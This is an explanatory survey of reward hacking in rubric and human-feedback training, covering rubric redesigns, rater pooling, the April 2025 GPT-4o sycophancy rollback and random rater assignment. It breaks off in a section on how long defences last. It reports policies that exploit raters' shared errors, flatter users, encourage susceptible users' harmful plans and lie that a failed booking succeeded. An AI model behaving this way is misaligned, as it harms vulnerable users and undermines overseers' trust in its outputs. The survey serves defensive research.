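The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which denies credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. If a group has three criteria and the policy independently meets each of the first two half the time, meeting the third raises the expected reward by only a quarter of the group's weight. If the policy meets each of the first two 90% of the time,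 the increase is 81% of the weight. The reward therefore favours finishing a nearly complete group over collecting easy points elsewhere.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each question's own rubric. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote both the rubrics and the criteria, but a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them.

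| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of criteria, answers limited in length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost in training, while making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing scores across criteria is itself harmful. But no version came close to the untrained model. The group scores are still summed, so extra material still raises the total, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

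Strict grouping may not be essential, since a judge that gave one score for the whole rubric did equally well. Training a model to imitate a set of good answers, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3, higher than training with any of the rewards in the table. However, it lowered scores on two exams with known answers.

Both alternatives to summing the criterion scores have drawbacks with human raters. A single score for the whole rubric would invite the halo effect, where one impressive quality sways the rater's judgment of the rest. Strict groups, which pass only if every criterion in them passes, would magnify rater errors. If a rater wrongly rejects each of five criteria 10% of the time, independently, a perfect answer passes the group only 59% of the time.

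### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single fixed rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by leaving a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at every training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a question, so the answers' scores stay comparable. If a model opens an answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the "well organized" criterion, the summary earns nothing when that criterion is left out.

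They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the gold score, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied the rubrics of two benchmarks that were not used in training. The table gives the average gold score late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
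| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains for the largest policy are substantial, but the medical gains could be chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run. The team repeated a run in only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the first, and was no better than without dropout.

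Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. In science, the largest policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping near step 200 without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with it. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford a stronger judge to find the peak. (The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.)

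A policy can get around dropout if several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria are near-copies and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains about 88% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. It raised the late gold score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings. However, the largest gain is from the repeated medical setting, based on the second run of each method. In the first runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

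Human raters could easily use dropout, and answering only half the criteria would save them time. But dropout only works against exploits tied to particular criteria. If an assertive tone improves a rater's verdict on every criterion, it raises the score whichever criteria remain.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before the policy does. RubricArmor, a system described by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, does this in repeated rounds:

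1. An attacking model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. A judge model checks that the answer earns full marks, and a second model confirms the defect.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves.

In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the rubric checks only that the answer says Paris. An answer that says Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks, so the system adds a criterion about the city's location.

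The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The average rubric hardly grew, so the gain didn't come from having more criteria.

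Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. These are final scores, so they don't show whether quality would fall with longer training. The team also calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect. The system relies on a model to confirm each defect, so that model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. Repairs can also be narrow. For example, a criterion about Paris's location won't catch a false claim about its population.

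The repaired criteria would apply equally well whether a person or a model does the rating. But the attacks include only answers that a judge model passes. To find answers that would fool people, a developer would have to show some of the attacks to human raters.

### Denying credit for empty assurances

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method for addressing vacuous credit, changes both the scoring and the rubric during training. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. In the stent example, the second score should be near zero because the answer doesn't include a question about where the patient lives.

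As a further check on most tasks, a small model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, and the policy earns reward when the small model gets them right. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

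On PubMedQA, where experts have labelled the correct answers, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over standard training with a fixed rubric, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best alternative training algorithm. On the hardest HealthBench questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 10.6 with standard training and 13.0 with MetaRubric, but an alternative algorithm reached 13.3. Removing the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by only 1.2 points.

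Fan and Yoon also retrained a policy from scratch with the final rubric, and it scored only 9.0. They conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, perhaps because each one addresses the mistakes the policy is making at the time. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Human raters could make a similar check by highlighting the sentence that meets each criterion. A rater who can't find one has a reason to withhold credit, which should stop many empty assurances. Highlighting wouldn't catch an answer that cites an invented guideline, because the rater can highlight the citation without knowing the guideline doesn't exist.

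## Does pooling many raters cancel the errors a model exploits?

If a tired rater misses that an answer cites an invented guideline, a colleague would probably catch it. But if the citation looks real to anyone who doesn't look it up, the colleague will approve it too. Christiano drew this distinction for groups of human overseers. He used *reliability amplification* for combining people who each lapse occasionally into a group that lapses much less often. In his example, a person feels an urge to do harm one day in a million, and the group should act on such an urge only one day in a billion. He called the separate problem of making a group harder to attack *security amplification*.

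### Nine raters and one exploit

Suppose each of nine raters accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of the others. A majority accepts it only if at least five raters slip at once, which happens about 2% of the time. Now suppose 10% of wrong answers carry an exploit that works on everyone. The majority accepts all of those and 2% of the rest, or about 12% in total. Adding more raters hardly helps:

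| Wrong answers with the shared exploit | One rater accepts | Majority of 9 accepts | Majority of 99 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 28% | 12% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 90% |

Training moves a policy toward the lower rows of this table. A rater's random lapse doesn't depend on what the policy wrote, so the policy can't learn to cause it, but exploiting an error that raters share earns reward every time. Selecting the highest-scoring draft has the same effect, even without training. If 10% of all drafts contain the exploit and it always earns the top score, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 drafts selects one with the exploit 81% of the time.

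Pooling can even make verdicts worse. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, the probability that a majority of independent voters is right approaches 1 as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time, and approaches 0 if each is wrong more than half the time. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters misjudged QuALITY answers 58.5% of the time after the policy's training. If that rate applied to every answer and the raters erred independently, a majority of nine would be wrong 70% of the time.

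### How many votes are nine raters worth?

Most real errors are partly shared between raters. Statisticians convert the correlation between raters' errors into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, nine raters count as about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more raters can never raise that number above about 3.3.

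*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested pooling with nine judge models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct label. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), while a simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two developers.

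People appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the label most people chose was treated as correct, so the estimate leaves out misreadings that most people share, which are the errors a policy could exploit most easily. Also, no policy had been trained to mislead these annotators.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, as a testable claim, that shared working conditions can push many raters' labels in the same direction, which reduces the effective sample size. For example, a three-minute deadline could skew nine contractors' labels the same way if it leads them all to skip looking up the same guideline.

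Errors from inconsistent raters don't necessarily cancel out either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two feedback datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show that the new verdicts were right.

Correlation matters more when a policy searches for errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how much a pool overrates, on average, the answer it selects from n drafts. If extreme errors are rare enough, and leaving aside errors that affect every draft equally, the limit is √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the pool's average error. The table shows how many drafts each pool could choose from before its limit equals that of one rater choosing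 from 16:

| Pool | Number of drafts |
|---|---|
| One rater | 16 |
| Nine raters, independent errors | 69 billion |
| Nine raters, correlation of 0.3 | About 1,500 |
| Any number of raters, correlation of 0.3 | At most about 10,000 |

Pooling still helps when errors are moderately correlated, but a developer can use up the benefit by selecting harder.

### Five ways to combine verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts matters most when raters disagree. Suppose nine raters score the two lisinopril answers from 0 to 10, and only two of them know about kidney function:

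| | Firm answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of seven raters | 9 | 7 |
| Each of the two who know about kidneys | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Median | 9 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 7 |

The firm answer wins a majority vote seven to two and has the higher median. The careful answer has the higher mean because the two informed raters gave the two answers such different scores. It also wins if the lowest score decides, which is equivalent to requiring unanimity. A fifth option is a *bridging rule*, which accepts an answer only if groups that usually disagree both approve of it.

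| Rule | What it resists | What it means for minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Independent slips, though one extreme score can still shift the result | Strong views count for more, which rewards exaggeration |
| Majority | Exploits that work on fewer than half of the raters | A minority's objection has no effect, however serious |
| Median | Extreme scores from fewer than half of the raters | The strength of a minority's objection has no effect |
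| Unanimity | Exploits that fail on at least one rater | A minority can block a harmful answer, but others can block an answer that the minority needs |
| Bridging | Exploits that appeal to only one group | An answer that only one group values fails |

Requiring unanimity is the strictest way to pool verdicts. If nine raters each independently accept a wrong answer 20% of the time, all nine accept it about once in two million cases. But if each accepts a right answer 90% of the time, all nine accept it only 39% of the time. Training on such verdicts would favour answers that nobody objects to, and those answers may be vague.

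How well bridging works depends on which groups the developer chooses. X's Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts, looks for agreement among people whose past ratings have differed. If a developer used two political groups to judge the lisinopril answers, the firm answer could easily satisfy both, because their disagreements are unrelated to kidney health. Pharmacists and patients would be a better pair, but the developer would have to know that expertise was the relevant difference.

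*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) uses the median of five judge models to score medical answers for seven kinds of harm. One model's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean, and another's scores for misinformation averaged only 0.4 times the mean. The median limits the influence of both models, but it can't correct an error that three of the five share. One of the five also wrote the answers being scored.

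An exploit that works on every rater passes under all five rules.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are implicitly using a voting rule. An and Du (2026) review work that takes this view in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others.

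The result concerns *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 units. The information is worth 3.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Collecting more votes from the same population would only estimate that 80% figure more precisely.

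Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from such comparisons alone, because a choice shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. However, they found that the reward model usually ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds independent random noise of the same kind to every answer. Occasional lapses by raters can fit this condition, but an exploit violates it because it raises the scores of only some answers.

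Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Given a safe and a harmful response to a prompt designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful one higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 20.3% with one version of the method and 13.4% with another. Accuracy at predicting which responses people found more helpful fell by about two percentage points.

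This remedy works because the raters' labels conflict. But if nearly all raters like an answer that gives a firm dose of lisinopril, the predicted range of ratings will be narrow, and even its low end will be high.

### Raters who misreport their views

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C, and who expects B to be A's main rival, can help A by ranking B last.

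In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a policy she likes better by misreporting. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their proof, she claims a strong preference about a feature that none of the raters cares about.

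A strategyproof method, which prevents raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences, can lower their average satisfaction. In the worst case, such a method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, so with nine raters it may achieve only a ninth. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater can leave the other eight dissatisfied, and the two options may both be bad.

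Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding the assumptions that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that policies can combine those features freely. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining error. A rater can then gain only a little by misreporting, and that gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons.

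None of this addresses a model that misleads honest raters. A strategyproof method encourages a rater to report what she believes about lisinopril, but the model's confident answer has already given her a false belief. The median limits the influence of a few dishonest or mistaken raters, but if the exploit works on more than half of all the raters, the median reflects their mistake.

### Ensembles of reward models

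Pooling reward models is much cheaper than pooling people, so researchers have tested it more often. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models almost always worked better than using one. With best-of-n, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single-model average, and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score came from another reward model, not from people.

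Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with real preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each into a reward model five times. For a given task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different answers more than half the time.

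That disagreement is useful because an answer that exploits one model's mistake may get a low score from another. Ensembles of five reward models beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. Using the ensemble's lowest score did worse than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

Some exploits persisted because every reward model made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Different random seeds made the reward models differ in some ways, but they were all trained on the same preference data.

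Later work found similar results. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used every combination of one to five evaluators to pick the best. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points on average and clearly reduced how much the evaluators overrated their picks. No rule for combining the scores was reliably better than the plain mean at picking correct answers. Choosing by the mean of all five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The answering model solves only 3% of problems on a single attempt, so stronger models may give different results.

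The same paper proves that evaluators' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If five evaluators each overrate an answer by two points, their scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help, because a shared error doesn't create any. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore allows that when judges agree, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias. Telling which is true requires outside evidence, such as a known answer.

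### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure at OpenAI involved ratings from far more people than sit on any jury. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

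Pooling ratings doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If agreeing with users raises the share of positive ratings from 60% to 65%, a million ratings would measure that five-point advantage very accurately without reducing it. Users can share this bias without sharing any opinions. Two people on opposite sides of an argument may each approve of a model that agrees with them, so even a bridging rule that compared approval across political groups would favour sycophancy.

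The episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem. The update also included newer data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the new reward.

The reward also differed from the nine-rater jury in that it combined ratings across many conversations, with each answer rated by the person the model was flattering. Nine outsiders reading one of those conversations might have judged it differently, since the model wasn't agreeing with them. A few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

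## Can rotation and random assignment stop a model from fitting individual raters?

Random assignment and rotation are meant for exploits that work on some raters but not on others. *Random assignment* gives each answer to a randomly chosen rater, regardless of who wrote the prompt. A stranger has less reason to approve of flattery than the user it was aimed at, and the GPT-4o update included ratings from such users. *Rotation* replaces raters from time to time, so that the same few people don't rate a policy's answers for a whole training run.

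### What a prompt gives away

Suppose a rater types, "I'm a nurse at the end of a double shift, and I'm pretty sure the starting dose of lisinopril is 40 milligrams." She has revealed her expertise, mood and opinion without giving her name. If she also rates the answer, a policy may get a higher rating by confirming the dose, skipping the explanation and sympathizing about the shift. It doesn't need a record of her earlier ratings, because it can learn from thousands of similar prompts that people who state an opinion like to see it confirmed.

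*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found such sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. The researchers also used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, by 23 features. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

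Newer models still adapt to the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta gave 14 models messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

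This experiment used synthetic users and doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour. The exact rates also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared three preference datasets. They subtracted how often the preferred response was less agreeable than its rival from how often it was more agreeable:

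| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People who judge as the user may favour agreement more, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Much of the preference was also for agreeing with true claims, which is the right response.

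### Two users in a hundred

Sycophancy can be a general habit of agreeing with everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy could also learn to treat a few susceptible users differently in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, to act as a therapist. Simulated users described problems such as smoking, gambling or theft, and another copy of the model rated each reply from the user's point of view. After each round, the team trained the policy to write more replies like the top-rated sixteenth and fewer like the bottom-rated sixteenth.

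Users whose backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded replies that encouraged their harmful plans, while users described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving properly with the rest. In one conversation, a trained policy told a pharmacist that her plan to sell medication from work for gambling money was "a clever one".

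The policy learned to target susceptible users even when nothing described them as gullible. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the only other difference between the groups was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to exploit this even faster. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

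Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy:

- **Safety data.** They mixed in examples from public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it made the policy look safer on standard tests.
- **A veto.** GPT-4o-mini checked the conversations, and the team left out those it judged harmful. They also tried more detailed instructions, a five-point scale of harm, and using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best.

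In another task, where a booking tool always failed, the policy first learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. With a veto, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The judge model could see the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception. In the therapy task, the judge removed most harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

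Ordinary tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem, because the trained policy scored the same on them as the original model when 2% of users were susceptible. No real people took part, so the study shows that training can produce this kind of targeting but not how often it happens in products. Both remedies also left the susceptible users rating their own conversations.

### How many raters must an exploit fool?

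If a stranger rates each conversation, the user's favourite colour no longer predicts who will judge the reply. The policy then has to use an exploit without knowing whether it will work. Suppose the exploit works on a fraction f of raters. It raises the reward by g with them and lowers it by l with everyone else. On average it pays only when

f·g > (1 − f)·l

which means that f must be greater than l/(g + l). If confirming the nurse's dose gains 1 point with raters who like it and costs 0.25 points with the rest, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The threshold depends heavily on how much the other raters mind:

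| Loss with the other raters, for a gain of 1 | Share of raters the exploit must fool |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any share above zero |
| 0.05 | More than 5% |
| 0.25 | More than 20% |
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 80% |

If 2% of raters are susceptible and the other values match the nurse example, using the exploit on everyone would gain 0.02 points per reply and lose 0.245. A policy that can identify the susceptible raters, as in the therapy experiment, keeps the gain and avoids the loss by using the exploit only on them. This calculation assumes that training averages the ratings; a majority vote would have a different threshold.

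An exploit that raises some raters' scores without lowering others' raises the average score, however few raters it fools. Rotation and random assignment therefore depend on raters disliking exploits that don't work on them, and there is little evidence on how strongly they do. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything liked a chatbot slightly less when it was more sycophantic than the baseline. However, they were judging a chatbot they had used themselves, and raters who weren't part of the conversation might mind sycophancy more or less. A developer could increase the penalty by telling raters to mark down unsupported agreement, but this might also make them reject answers that agree with the user for good reason.

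The threshold also explains why rotation helps. Suppose a policy might find 100 exploits, each of which works on 10% of people. With a very large pool of raters, none would be worth using. In a fixed pool of 10, an exploit is worth using if it works on three or more raters, and about seven of the 100 would. In a fixed pool of 40, an exploit has to work on at least nine, and only one or two would. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Bringing in new raters has the same effect as enlarging the pool, provided the reward model also keeps learning from the earlier raters' judgments. If the developer retrains it only on the latest ten raters, it will fit those ten. Rotation doesn't help against an exploit that works on 30% of people, because the new raters will be just as susceptible on average.

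### When random assignment fails

Random assignment isn't possible when the training signal is the user's own rating, as with a thumbs-up button. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are normally harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. They note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, as the HH-RLHF raters did.

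Rotation and random assignment also fail when an exploit works on most raters. Wen and colleagues assigned problems to raters at random and removed raters with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining raters still accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers in one setting. If an exploit fools 65% of raters, it raises the policy's average reward unless each rater who catches it lowers the reward by almost twice as much as each fooled rater raises it.

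The third problem is that a policy may be able to predict who will judge its answer. A developer has good reasons to send medical questions to nurses and French prompts to French speakers, but the prompt then gives information about the rater. Suppose 10% of raters are susceptible to an exploit, and the exploit raises expected reward only when the chance of getting a susceptible rater is above 20%. Using it on every prompt would lower the average reward. But using it only on prompts with a certain feature would raise the average reward if that feature is more than 2.25 times as common among prompts sent to susceptible raters as among those sent to other raters. If only 2% of raters are susceptible, the feature must be more than 12 times as common.

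### Keeping writers, raters and testers apart

These failures suggest that raters should not judge answers to their own prompts. Removing names from the prompts may not be enough, because people can be recognized by how they write. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each of three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. On CommonsenseQA, its scores for those five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but on the much larger MNLI they were below 0.5.

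The crowdworkers' habits also helped BERT answer the questions. On OpenBookQA, giving the model each writer's ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. When Geva and colleagues tested it on writers not seen in training, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. These crowdworkers wrote examples and did not rate outputs, so the study shows that a model can recognize someone who writes many examples, but not that it can learn a rater's habits from ratings alone.

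OpenAI mostly kept the two roles apart for InstructGPT. Its contractors wrote prompts for the earliest versions, but most of the later prompts came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who didn't write the prompt may misread what the customer wanted. They asked raters to do their best to infer the user's intent, but this could bring sycophancy back, since a rater who reads that the nurse is "pretty sure" may conclude that she wants confirmation.

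A developer should also remove cues that reveal the rater, such as ID numbers, saved profiles or the name of the team that will receive the answer. Other personal details can stay in prompts if the developer assigns raters at random, because they then don't help the policy predict who will judge the answer. The experiment with favourite colours suggests that removing every personal detail would be impractical, and a good answer may depend on some of them.

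The finished policy then needs testing on raters whose judgments were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group for this, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the training raters did. They also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the groups they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out.

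The 2.8-point gap suggests that the reward models learned little that was specific to individual raters. But the separate group came from the same vendors and judged without an answer key, so the test could not detect mistakes that both groups share.

### What random assignment costs in peer review

Scientific conferences face a related problem. A dishonest reviewer may claim an interest in a friend's paper to praise it, or in a rival's paper to reject it. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets organizers set a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper, then finds the random assignment that best matches reviewers to papers within those limits. The limits hold whatever interests a reviewer claims.

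On data reconstructed from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference, capping the probability of each reviewer-paper pairing at 50% preserved 90.8% of the best possible match quality. A developer could use the same method to send most medical answers to medically trained raters without making the choice of rater predictable.

However, a limit of 50% is weak compared with the threshold. If a susceptible rater will judge a policy's answer half the time, an exploit raises the expected reward whenever the gain exceeds the loss. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.25, the limit would have to be 20%, which could mean a worse match between raters and answers. The limit must also cover everyone on whom the exploit works. If five raters share a weakness and each has a 10% chance of being the answer's only judge, the exploit still has a 50% chance of reaching one of them. Jecmen and colleagues' method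 can also keep reviewers from the same institution off the same paper, and a developer could similarly avoid putting raters with the same training on one jury.

The analogy with peer review is imperfect because a dishonest reviewer tries to influence who reviews a paper, whereas in alignment training the raters are honest and the policy learns to influence their verdicts. The peer-review experiments measured how well reviewers matched papers and whether a simulated dishonest reviewer could get assigned the paper she wanted, but not whether the reviews became more accurate.

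### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested rotation or random assignment directly as a defence in training. Researchers use random assignment, but to keep their own measurements fair. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), three randomly chosen annotators graded each essay, and no annotator saw two essays from the same series of revisions. Neither that study nor the one by Wen and colleagues compared random assignment with an alternative.

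Existing records are unlikely to settle the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists random selection of raters as one of several choices that vary widely between developers, who often don't fully explain them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs and usually lack any record of what raters had seen before. Without IDs, nobody can check afterwards whether a policy did better with the raters it had trained on.

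Researchers could start with an inexpensive simulation that repeats the therapy experiment but has a randomly chosen simulated user rate each conversation, then check whether the policy still targets the susceptible 2%. In a study with people, they could train one policy on the prompt writers' own ratings and another on strangers' ratings, then compare the two using new raters and questions with known answers.

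## Do these defences hold against a model that out-persuades every rater?

Pooling, rotation and random assignment all fail once a model can convince every rater. A pessimist can argue that this will eventually happen, from three premises:

1. People's weaknesses as judges are largely fixed.
2. Models get better every year at finding outputs that exploit those weaknesses.
3. Every defence only makes an exploit harder to find.

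If all three are true, each defence works for a while and then fails, and it matters mainly how long it lasts.

### How much time does a defence buy?

Suppose a defence means that training has to search through F times as many outputs to find an exploit, and that search capacity doubles every T months. After t months, capacity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). This factor reaches F after T × log2(F) months, which is how long the defence delays the exploit.

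Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. A fictitious guideline about lisinopril convinces nearly every rater and turns up in one of every 10,000 drafts. A limit on length makes it 16 times rarer. If search capacity doubles every six months, training needs four doublings to make up the difference, so the limit buys 24 months. Other values give the following delays:

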